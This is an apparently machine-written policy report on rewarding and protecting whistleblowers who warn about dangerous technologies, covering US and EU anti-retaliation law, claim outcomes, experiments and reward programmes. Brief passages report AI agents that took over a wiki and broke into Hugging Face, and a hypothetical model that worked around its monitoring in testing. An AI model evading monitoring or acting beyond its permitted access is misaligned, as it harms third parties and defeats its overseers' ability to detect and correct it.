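# Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers who report high-stakes technology risks

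## What are whistleblower rewards, and why consider them for dangerous technologies?

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it. A whistleblower reward is a payment for such a report. In a typical reward programme, a public agency investigates the report, collects a fine or repayment from the wrongdoer (the sanction), and gives the whistleblower a share. The United States runs such programmes for securities and commodities trading. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) recommend that people who report breaches by artificial intelligence companies also receive a percentage of any resulting sanction.

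A worker who reveals that a reactor is unsafe, or that an AI company has hidden a bad test result, may lose a career to protect people who are mostly strangers. If too few workers take that risk, dangers that somebody already knows about stay hidden. Paying whistleblowers might persuade more workers to report. But most of the evidence on such payments comes from fraud, tax and finance, where the wrongdoing has usually already happened and an accountant can add up the loss. It is far from obvious that payments would also work for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

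### Who reports, and to whom

In 1985, the researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined whistleblowing as when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to people who may be able to do something about them. *The Sound of Silence*, a review from the office of Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, calls this perhaps the most frequently used definition. It suits new technologies because it covers practices that are illegitimate but not illegal.

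Most whistleblowers are insiders, meaning current or former workers or contractors who know something the public does not. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards of whistleblower protection for the member states, also covers shareholders, board members, volunteers, suppliers' staff and job applicants who learned of a breach while negotiating for the job. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 well-known cases, at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault. The two clear exceptions were Harry Markopolos, who warned about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who investigated polluted drinking water.

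An insider can make an internal disclosure (to a manager, a compliance office or the board), an external disclosure (to an authority such as a regulator) or a public disclosure (to the press or the public at large). *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a 2025 policy paper, classifies a disclosure as public if it goes to anyone outside both the company and the relevant government bodies. By that definition, even a confidential conversation with an independent safety laboratory is a public disclosure.

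Whistleblowers tend to move from internal to external reporting. Half of those in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report outside the organisation, and over 80 per cent made their last report outside it. One explanation, from Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, is that when an organisation punishes or discourages people who speak up internally, the bad practice typically gets worse until someone goes to the press or a government agency.

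Retaliation is harm done to a person for reporting. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists dismissal, punitive transfers, harassment, reduced hours, withheld promotions and threats of these. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of their cases. They drew those cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so the figure can't be generalised to ordinary employees whose concerns never become public.

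### Protection, reward and social reward

Whistleblower protection compensates workers for what they lose through retaliation. If a company fires a worker for reporting, she may get back her job or lost pay, provided that her report is a protected disclosure, meaning that an anti-retaliation law covers what she reported, to whom and how. Even when this works perfectly, she ends up roughly where she began, except that she has spent months in litigation.

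A reward is a gain that depends on the report's results, not on whether anyone retaliated. Someone whose report proves wrong can keep her protection if she had good grounds for making it (a "reasonable belief" in legal terms), but she will collect nothing from a programme that pays out of sanctions. A retired engineer with a secure pension has little use for protection but might still respond to a reward.

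Social rewards come from outside the state, and include esteem, honours, career help and private money for legal bills. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which published Ganz and Koch's guide, runs a defence grant fund and connects insiders with lawyers who often work for free.

These categories overlap a little in real laws. Ganz and Koch favour doubling the back pay of a worker who has suffered retaliation, which turns part of the compensation into a gain. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a ban on retaliation as a "strong social signal" that governments value whistleblowing, so a protective law may also confer some esteem. The distinction is still worth keeping because the three are not equally easy to justify. A ban on retaliation requires only restraint from a company, and Bullock and Arnold report that even commentators who usually oppose AI regulation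 have reacted favourably to it. The case for paying people depends on the further argument that protection alone leaves too many of them silent.

### Why insiders matter

The European Union argues for protecting whistleblowers, in the preamble to its directive, on the ground that people who work for an organisation are "often the first to know" about threats to the public that arise there. The preamble adds that the businesses that make and distribute unsafe products hold most of the evidence about them. Bullock and Arnold think outsiders are at a greater disadvantage in AI, where often only the people who helped to build a particular model can recognise its risks. Trade secrecy and copyright also keep outsiders from examining AI systems. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2018, treats whistleblowing as a possible way around these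 barriers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index on which major developers averaged 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects once in use. Those scores are two years old, and outside checks are growing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Good auditors would make outsiders less reliant on insiders, but the auditors would still depend on what the company chose to show them.

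To support their case, Ganz and Koch cite Katyal, who reports that whistleblowers in other industries bring 40 per cent of fraud to light, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. These figures make it plausible that insiders notice things that formal checks miss, but they cover only fraud and don't show how many hidden technological dangers insiders would report.

The AI incidents of 2026 are a better guide to what outsiders can and cannot find. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, OpenAI's software agents took over a German-language wiki, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it. When other agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies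 to police themselves*, an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Outsiders were able to discover these events, though late, because the agents had affected other people's computers. Since a bad result from an internal test has no such outside effect, the public may not learn of the danger until it causes harm, unless an insider speaks up.

### Four differences between a technology danger and a fraud

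A case in which a hospital bills a public insurer for scans it never performed has four features that a warning about a dangerous technology may lack. The money has already been lost, the false bills show how much, a statute forbids the conduct, and the government can recover the sum plus a penalty.

The harm has not happened yet, and a good warning may prevent it, leaving no disaster to prove the whistleblower right. Whistleblower law covers some future events. The European directive, for example, includes reasonable suspicions about rule breaches that are "very likely to occur", but a future harm need not involve breaking a rule.

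The size of the risk is also uncertain. An auditor can count false bills, but nobody can measure the chance that a new AI model helps someone shut down a power grid, and Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely severe harms from AI are. Lawmakers tend to respond by demanding something concrete. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", and Bullock and Arnold expect that it would probably not cover fears of highly speculative harms. But LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in its comments on the California report that because nobody knows which risks will occur, governments gain a good deal from being ready to receive and act on reports.

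The conduct may also break no law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model, with a little manipulation, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold conclude that before one, the illegality is "highly uncertain". Bommasani and colleagues similarly point out that a company that ignores its own safety policy may endanger the public without violating any statute. The current and former AI company employees who signed the "right to warn" letter in 2024 complained that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

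Finally, a programme that pays whistleblowers a share of fines may have no money to pay them. If no law forbids the conduct, no agency collects a fine. Even if a law does forbid it, the largest penalties may come only after a catastrophe, when the whistleblower's information is least useful.

Not every technological danger has all four features. A carmaker that conceals a known defect in vehicles already on the road resembles the hospital in that the hazard exists, engineers can estimate it, and safety law applies. Evidence about rewards in vehicle safety should therefore apply to AI better than evidence from tax evasion does, though neither is enough to decide what to do about a danger that is lawful and still hypothetical.

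### An engineer and a missing result

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company reads the safety report published with the company's new model and notices that a worrying result is missing. In an internal test, the model had worked around the monitoring meant to catch its misbehaviour. She does not know why the report leaves this out. A colleague may have rerun the test and found a fault in it, or a manager may have wanted to avoid delaying the launch. Much of her pay is unvested equity, shares that become hers only if she is still employed on certain future dates. She has also signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids her to share internal information.

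Her options look something like this:

- She can say nothing. Her job, her shares and her friendships at work are safe, and the risk passes to people who do not know that it exists. If harm follows, she may one day have to explain her silence.
- She can ask inside the company, starting with her manager or whoever wrote the report. This is the cheapest way to learn whether the omission has an innocent explanation. It also identifies her as the person who noticed, so that if a regulator hears of the matter later, the company will guess who told.
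- She can go to an authority. If the law covers her report she has some protection, but she may be unable to tell in advance whether it does. She risks dismissal, the loss of her shares and a claim for breach of contract, and the agency may lack the expertise or the power to do anything.
- She can tell a journalist or an outside safety group. Attention may come quickly. Her legal position is at its weakest here, and the details that make her story credible might also help a competitor or an attacker.
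- She can resign, and give up the unvested shares. If she leaves quietly, the company loses a worried employee and the public learns nothing. If she means to speak afterwards, the confidentiality agreement still binds her.

Leaving can bring further losses. Bullock and Arnold recount how, in May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement agreements, which forbid a worker to criticise the employer, or lose equity that had already vested. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Ganz and Koch point out that dismissal can also end the engineer's right to remain in the country if her visa depends on her employer.

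A conventional reward programme would improve only one of these options, reporting to an authority, and only if the authority then collected money.

### Leaks, safety reports and bug bounties

Whistleblowing resembles several other ways of passing on information. If the engineer sent the model's code to a competitor in return for a job, she would be leaking for her own ends. Motive is a less useful way to tell such a leak from whistleblowing than whether the information concerns wrongdoing or danger, and whether the recipient can do something about it. *The Sound of Silence* reports that experts look at the perceived motive and the kind of act reported, but admit that the line is often "thin and fuzzy". Ganz and Koch want the law to ignore motive altogether, because employers use mixed motives to defeat valid claims. They are right, especially when rewards are offered, because a reward deliberately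 adds a selfish motive and a test of pure intentions would disqualify the people it attracts.

A person can be a whistleblower in the everyday sense without having made a legally protected disclosure. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for what it called mishandling of sensitive information. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputes this. A member of Congress called them whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, reserved judgment on the firings but said that California's protections cover reports to the government or within the company, and that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations.

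Ordinary safety reporting, by contrast, gives an organisation information it has asked for. Aviation depends on such reporting, and European aviation law protects workers who report their own honest mistakes, an approach known as "just culture". The engineer's colleagues were doing routine safety work when they logged the worrying test. Whistleblowing begins when she asks why the result disappeared. The distinction matters legally because an employer may argue that a safety researcher who raised an alarm was only doing her job and so is not protected as a whistleblower.

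Bug bounties are the easiest to confuse with whistleblower rewards, since both pay people to report problems. In a bug bounty, a company invites outside testers to look for flaws in its software, or for ways past an AI model's safeguards, and pays for each one that meets its published terms. The company wants the information and sets the price. The testers have no job there to lose, but they face a different legal risk because companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. Bommasani and colleagues therefore discuss a "safe harbour" for outside evaluators separately from whistleblower protection. A skilled tester might discover that the engineer's model can evade its monitoring, but wouldn't learn through the bounty that the company already knew and had left it out of the report.

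## How does the law protect people who report danger, and does it work?

American employers can ordinarily dismiss a worker for any reason or for none. Anti-retaliation laws are exceptions to this rule, and Congress has mostly added them one industry at a time. One office in the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the whistleblower provisions of 25 statutes, on subjects as different as food safety, trucking and securities fraud. OSHA had 114 people for this work in 2025. No general federal law protects a private-sector worker simply for reporting that something endangers the public, so a whistleblower's protection depends on where she works and which rule the danger violates.

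### A retaliation claim, step by step

Suppose an airline dismisses a maintenance engineer three weeks after she tells her manager that a colleague has been signing off inspections he never did. Her report must first count as a protected disclosure, which means it must concern a subject the law covers and go to a recipient the law accepts. False inspection records breach federal aviation rules, and the aviation whistleblower law covers reports to an employer as well as to the government. If she had told only a newspaper, she would probably have no claim.

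A whistleblower is protected even if her report turns out to be wrong, provided that she reasonably believed it. Ganz and Koch describe the test as whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same in equivalent circumstances. Under most of these statutes, she must have believed that somebody broke a rule.

She must then show that the airline knew of her report, that it acted against her, and that the report was a "contributing factor" in that action. She must show that each of these is more likely true than not, but the report need not have been the main reason.

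If she manages that, the burden shifts to the airline, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Suppose she had also missed several shifts. The airline would have to show that it would have dismissed her for the absences even if she had never spoken up, perhaps by pointing to other engineers it dismissed for the same thing. Showing that absence is a good reason for dismissal is not enough. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she wins. On paper the test is generous to workers, because in ordinary civil litigation the plaintiff carries the burden throughout.

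A whistleblower starts by filing a complaint with the Labor Department, typically within 30 to 180 days, depending on the statute, according to the National Law Review. Investigators then check that the complaint meets the statute's basic requirements, ask the employer for its side, let the worker reply, interview witnesses and sometimes try to mediate, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a briefing for employers by the law firm Conn Maciel Carey. Under the aviation, nuclear and finance laws, either party can then ask for a fresh hearing before one of the department's administrative law judges, and later appeal to a federal court. Workers who report hazards under the general workplace safety law are in a weaker position, because only the department's lawyers can take their cases to court.

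The remedies usually include reinstatement, back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal fees. Some statutes add punitive damages. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a worker recover lost company shares too, but existing statutes do not explicitly mention equity, so workers paid largely in shares cannot be sure of recovering a large part of their pay.

### Motive and cause in Murray v. UBS

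Trevor Murray's case shows how much can depend on the words "contributing factor". Murray joined the bank UBS in 2011 as a strategist to write research on mortgage-backed securities. Federal rules required him to write it independently of the bank's traders. According to the Second Circuit's appeals ruling in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), he told a supervisor in December 2011 and again in January 2012 that two traders were pressing him to publish reports that supported their business. UBS dismissed him about a month later. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, and a jury awarded him $903,300.

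In 2022 the appeals court threw out the award because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in February 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, a whistleblower must prove that the report contributed to the employer's action but need not prove retaliatory intent. A manager who moves a whistleblower out of her job because of her report has therefore illegally treated her worse, even if he sincerely wanted to spare her stress. The ruling also matters outside finance. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) counts about a dozen other federal whistleblower statutes that use the same standard.

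In February 2025 the Second Circuit vacated Murray's award again, over one judge's dissent. The trial judge had told jurors that his reports were a contributing factor if they "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The court held that this was too loose, because a report must actually help to cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. Her report affected how the dismissal came about, but may have had no part in the decision itself. Murray cited rulings from ten other appeals courts that had used the looser wording, but the Second Circuit replied that none of them had considered whether it was suitable for a jury. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s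 Jury Award* (2025).

### Reactors, aircraft and listed companies

The two-step test is much the same in three otherwise very different statutes. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers. AIR21, a law passed in 2000, protects aviation workers, and in 2020 Congress extended it from airlines to aircraft manufacturers. Sarbanes-Oxley, which borrows its burden of proof from AIR21, protects people who work for companies listed on a stock exchange.

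| | Nuclear (section 211) | Aviation (AIR21) | Listed companies (Sarbanes-Oxley) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main employers covered | Nuclear licence holders, Energy Department contractors | Airlines, aircraft manufacturers, their suppliers | Listed companies and their contractors |
| Subject of the report | Breaches of nuclear safety law | Breaches of aviation safety rules | Certain frauds, breaches of securities rules |
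| Time limit for a complaint | 180 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Right to move the case to a federal trial court if the department is slow | After one year | None | After 180 days |

The nuclear and aviation laws are the better models for a dangerous technology, because they protect warnings about physical harm that has not happened yet. They too refer to breaches of rules, but regulators have written such detailed rules for reactors and aircraft that a serious hazard usually involves breaking at least one. The same statutory wording would protect far fewer warnings in an industry with few safety rules. Sarbanes-Oxley might still protect an engineer at a listed company who believed the company had deceived investors about a danger, but it would not protect her if the company took the same risk openly.

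### The European directive

The European Union's whistleblower directive replaces this industry-by-industry approach with one scheme for many areas of EU law, including product safety, transport, nuclear safety and the environment. National laws put it into effect and may go further. The directive covers reports of unlawful acts and of acts that defeat the purpose of the rules, so it can protect some warnings about loopholes.

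The directive requires workers to prove less than American law does. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the report caused it, and the employer must justify its action. An American worker has to prove the connection herself. California is closer to the European position. Ganz and Koch cite a state law under which dismissal or discipline within 90 days of a protected report counts as retaliation by default.

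The other large difference is that European law protects some workers who go public. A European worker can choose to report internally or go straight to an authority. If she has reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, she can go to the press and keep her protection. She may go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage, or that the authority is likely to let the matter drop or expose her to retaliation. Ganz and Koch call protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States. That is broadly true for workers at private companies, though a separate statute gives federal civil servants some protection.

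Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that American law punishes workers for taking a warning to the wrong audience, and that protection should depend on the warning instead. This goes too far for some technologies, since a public account of how to defeat a reactor's safeguards could itself cause the harm. The European conditions are a reasonable compromise because they make the press a fallback for when the authorities fail or time is short. They work better for a worker who expects an accident next month than for one who expects it in five years and would struggle to argue that the danger is "imminent".

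### How claims end

Scholars initially praised Sarbanes-Oxley as one of the most protective whistleblower laws in the world. Richard Moberly, a law professor, tested that reputation in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) by obtaining the Labor Department's case files and coding more than 700 decisions with his assistants. His sample covered the 470 cases that workers filed between August 2002 and July 2005 and all 236 administrative appeals filed up to June 2006, according to The D&O Diary, a legal blog. OSHA decided 361 of the cases, and employees won 13 of them (3.6 per cent), according to The Employment Law Group. Employees won 6.5 per cent of appeals to the department's judges.

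Moberly found two main causes. In testimony to Congress quoted by Fulcrum Inquiry (2008), he said the judges had found that over 95 per cent of cases failed to meet some legal requirement, such as reporting the right kind of misconduct to the right person or filing within what was then a 90-day limit. The other cause was the burden of proof. According to Compliance Week, he concluded that OSHA had tended to misapply the employee-friendly test, and employers won almost 90 per cent of the cases that were decided on causation.

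The later record is no better. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) obtained figures showing that OSHA upheld 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211 between 2002 and May 2011. The percentages below compare the three laws, using totals of OSHA's annual counts for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome at OSHA, 2018–2023 | Nuclear | Aviation | Sarbanes-Oxley | All statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
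| Complaint upheld | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Settled | 27.0% | 16.7% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Dismissed | 57.2% | 68.2% | 58.0% | 56.9% |
| Moved to federal court | 3.8% | 0% | 11.1% | 1.7% |
| Withdrawn | 10.7% | 12.4% | 10.3% | 16.3% |
| Number of cases | 159 | 484 | 803 | 19,003 |

In fiscal 2023, the latest year on OSHA's *Data and Statistics* page as of May 2026, the agency upheld 23 of 3,649 complaints under all statutes, dismissed 2,154 and recorded 868 settlements. These counts exclude complaints that never became formal cases. In fiscal 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases, though some of the remaining complaints belonged with a different agency.

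The top line doesn't measure the share of mistreated whistleblowers who get justice, because employers that expect to lose have good reason to settle, and many of the strongest claims therefore never reach a decision. About a quarter of all cases end in a settlement. OSHA's counts don't show what workers received in these settlements, which might be a year's salary or a neutral reference. They also omit what workers later win before a judge or jury, and some of the dismissed complaints must have deserved dismissal. Still, workers won only about one in fifty of the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints that OSHA ruled on between 2018 and 2023. Someone deciding whether to speak up can expect a settlement at best, and is very unlikely to get a formal finding in her favour.

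### Does protection bring in weak reports?

Critics of these laws worry that if a report makes a worker hard to dismiss, a poor performer who fears for his job has a reason to make one up. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) studied this using a game-theoretic model and a laboratory experiment with 648 participants at the University of Hamburg.

In each round, an employer chose whether to enrich herself at a third party's expense. An employee, who was either more or less productive than the available replacement, saw the choice and could ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had reported. The employer could then dismiss the employee, but in the version with protection she could not dismiss one who had reported. The model predicted that protection would increase true reports, as well as false reports from less productive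 employees, and that on balance it would increase detection and reduce misconduct.

Reporting changed much as predicted. With protection, the share of highly productive workers who reported real misconduct rose from 64 to 89 per cent. Among less productive workers with innocent employers, the share who made false reports also rose, from 23 to 81 per cent. But prosecutors became warier and investigated 65 per cent of reports, down from 93 per cent. As a result, 38 per cent of misconduct went undetected with protection, compared with 29 per cent without it, and employers were no less likely to misbehave.

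The payoffs in the game make the prosecutors' caution look sensible. A prosecutor lost 10 points by investigating a true report, 20 by investigating a false one, 20 by ignoring a true one and none by ignoring a false one. If *p* is the chance that a report is true, a prosecutor loses an average of 10*p* + 20(1 − *p*) points by investigating and 20*p* by ignoring it, so investigating is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Protection reduced the share of reports that were true from 71 per cent to 58 per cent, below the level at which they were worth investigating.

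Weak claims were only part of the explanation, because prosecutors also seem to have distrusted protected reports more than the facts warranted. Mechtenberg and colleagues ran another version that protected workers only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. False reports became rare and 76 per cent of reports were true, yet prosecutors still investigated only 79 per cent of them, well below the rate without any protection.

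The experiment probably exaggerates the temptation to lie. Its protection was certain and a false report carried no penalty, whereas a real worker faces the odds in the table above and may damage her career by making one. A real report can also come with documents, which help an investigator judge how strong it is. The finding about investigators applies better to real cases. An agency that receives warnings about an unfamiliar technology will often struggle to tell which are sound. If a new law doubles the warnings without adding people who can assess them, more danger may go unnoticed than before.

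### What happens when losing a job costs less

Evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income workers lose if they are dismissed for any reason. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The rise in violations suggests that the extra complaints were not mostly frivolous. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, which supports the idea that fear had been keeping workers quiet. An earlier version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law which completely prevented job losses among whistleblowers would raise complaints by 36.9 per cent. No actual law does that, so the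 figure is better taken as an upper limit on what this kind of protection could add.

Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, found the same pattern in reverse after North Carolina halved its unemployment benefits. The workers who still filed harassment charges brought stronger cases. Thus, when losing a job costs more, people whose complaints are sound but hard to prove stay silent, and a warning about an uncertain future danger is very likely to be hard to prove.

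Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, compared American states before and after their courts began to forbid dismissals that violate public policy, including dismissals for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. Workplace injury and illness rates fell by 11 to 13 per cent, an improvement that appeared within a year and lasted for several. Statutes against retaliation had a weaker and less consistent effect, except in states where they carried large penalties. The court-made rule let workers sue for punitive damages, which can far exceed lost wages, so employers had more to fear from breaking it.

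This is the best evidence that protection can reduce physical danger, and it suggests that the size of the penalty matters more than the existence of a law. It doesn't isolate the effect of protecting whistleblowers, because the same rule also protected injured workers who claimed compensation. Employers with frequent injuries also see regularly what their hazards cost. A company whose technology might cause one catastrophe in twenty years doesn't, and could go on thinking that silence saves it money.

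### What protection cannot repair

Delay harms even workers who win. OSHA's pending investigations were 151 days old on average in fiscal 2025, down about a month from the year before, and an investigation is only the first stage. The Supreme Court's refusal left Murray without his award nearly fourteen years after his dismissal. Europeans also face delays. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse who truthfully reported her employer and lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. In the United States, OSHA has proposed keeping only general workplace safety cases and moving the other 24 statutes, including the nuclear, aviation and finance laws, to a new civil rights office, along with 38 of its 114 staff. This may move the backlog rather than reduce it. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks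 Efficiency Concerns* (2026) reported worries that the plan would create practical problems for workers seeking remedies.

Many reprisals are hard to prove. Sussek, in a University of Chicago dissertation, lists shunning by co-workers, verbal abuse and poor performance reviews. Poor reviews are a particular problem because an employer can use them to punish a whistleblower and later cite them to justify a dismissal. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey advises employers to document their decisions carefully and to call a lawyer early when a whistleblower complains. This is sound advice, but dishonest employers can follow it too. A 90-day presumption of retaliation helps workers whose employers retaliate quickly, but not those whose employers wait until the period ends.

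Blacklisting is even harder for the law to address. The European directive forbids it by name, including informal agreements across an industry, but an applicant who never hears back seldom learns why. Employers don't need an agreement, since each may decide separately that a known whistleblower is a risk. In a specialised field with few employers, a worker can win her case against her former employer and still be unable to find another job. Back pay would cover her lost wages up to the judgment, and front pay might cover some of those she loses afterwards, but neither would return her to her profession. *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, a report by researchers who have studied whistleblowers since 2010, counts the time whistleblowers lose as a cost separate from reduced earnings.

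A retaliation claim also does nothing about the danger. It determines only whether an employer treated a worker unlawfully. A different agency is responsible for the inspections that worried the airline's engineer, and it may or may not look into them. Ganz and Koch think potential whistleblowers stay silent mainly because they expect nobody to act. The European directive tries to counter that expectation with deadlines. Whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

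## How do existing programmes pay people who report?

Governments that pay whistleblowers do so in two main ways. In a qui tam suit, the whistleblower sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of any money recovered. In an agency programme, she sends a tip to a regulator, which decides whether to investigate, whether to bring a case and how much to pay her.

The difference matters most when officials do nothing, because a whistleblower can usually pursue a qui tam claim without them but cannot force an agency to act on a tip.

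### Suing under the False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union army. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to make one, can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim.

In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*, the appeals judge Don Willett (2026) explains that a whistleblower files a suit under seal, so that only the court and the government know of it. The government then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. Courts can extend this period, and it often lasts for years. If the government takes over, it runs the case and the whistleblower helps. If it declines, she can continue alone at her own expense.

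The whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government takes over the case and 25 to 30 per cent if it doesn't. If the hospital from the earlier example billed a public insurer $2 million for scans it never performed, triple the loss would be $6 million. Leaving aside the penalties, she would get between $900,000 and $1.5 million with the government's help, or between $1.5 million and $1.8 million if she won alone. Most cases settle for less than triple the loss.

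The Federal Bar Association's *Qui Tam News* (2026) reported record recoveries and record filings under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025. The Justice Department put that year's settlements and judgments at over $6.8 billion, most of it from health care, and counted 1,297 new qui tam suits.

The Act reaches a dangerous technology only if somebody has misled the government about it in order to be paid. In 2022, for example, the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle a suit by a former employee, Brian Markus, who alleged that it had misrepresented how well it met the cybersecurity rules in its federal contracts. Markus received $2.61 million, or 29 per cent of the settlement. His claim concerned what the company had told the government about its safeguards, so it did not depend on a disaster. If the company had taken the same risks while working only for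 private customers, it would have owed nothing under the Act.

Whistleblowers who go on alone also face a limit, as Brook Jackson's case shows. In September 2020 she joined Ventavia, a company that ran three sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial. Over roughly two weeks, she repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were not following the trial's rules, and recommended that they stop enrolling patients until they fixed the problems. She then contacted the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia dismissed her the same day.

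Jackson sued in January 2021, and later alleged that Pfizer had given the government fabricated or manipulated data. The government declined to take over the suit. When she continued it herself, the government joined the case and asked the court to dismiss her claims, arguing that they lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden several agencies. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal and rejected her separate claim for retaliation, so no jury heard her evidence.

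The government may well have been right about her suit. But the Act lets officials end a case even after they have declined to join it, and officials who are buying or promoting a technology can have their own reasons to end a case about its dangers.

### Is qui tam constitutional?

Defendants have recently argued that qui tam suits, in which a private person sues in the government's name, are unconstitutional. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, brought such a suit against Florida Medical Associates and several other health companies in 2019. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that qui tam suits violate the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution, which governs how officers of the United States are appointed. The judge reasoned that a person who brings one acts as an officer without having been appointed.

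On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit unanimously overturned that ruling. According to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), it held that qui tam whistleblowers are not officers, and sent the case back to the trial court to consider two other arguments: that qui tam hands private people executive power that belongs to the president, and that it keeps the president from fulfilling the duty to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counts four other federal appeals courts that have upheld qui tam, and expects suits to continue as before. The defendants had until 30 November to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

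The danger to qui tam comes mainly from the Supreme Court. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the qui tam provisions had long been in a "constitutional twilight zone". The law firm Seyfarth notes that two more justices, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, agreed that the court should consider the question in a suitable case. Four justices must vote to hear a case for the court to accept it. Drug and health companies have raised the same objections in other appeals. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that the appeals court in one of these, *Penelow*, heard argument in March 2026 and then sent the case to mediation, so it may end without a ruling.

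Qui tam is lawful throughout the United States for now, but a legislature would be taking a risk by relying on it to reward people for reporting a new kind of danger. An agency programme avoids that risk because a public official decides whether to bring each case.

### A tip to the SEC, from submission to payment

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, runs the best-known agency programme. Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis.

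Suppose an engineer at a listed battery maker learns that the company has told investors its new battery passed a fire test that it failed. The SEC punishes companies for deceiving investors, though it does not regulate battery fires. The engineer can submit a tip through the SEC's website. If she wants to remain anonymous, a lawyer must submit it for her, and she must reveal her identity to the SEC before it will pay her.

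Her tip must be voluntary, which means she has to submit it before the SEC asks her about the subject. It must also be original, meaning that it comes from her own knowledge or analysis. She doesn't have to tell her employer first. If she does, and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her tip as though it had arrived on the day of her internal report, so anyone who tips off the SEC in the meantime doesn't get ahead of her.

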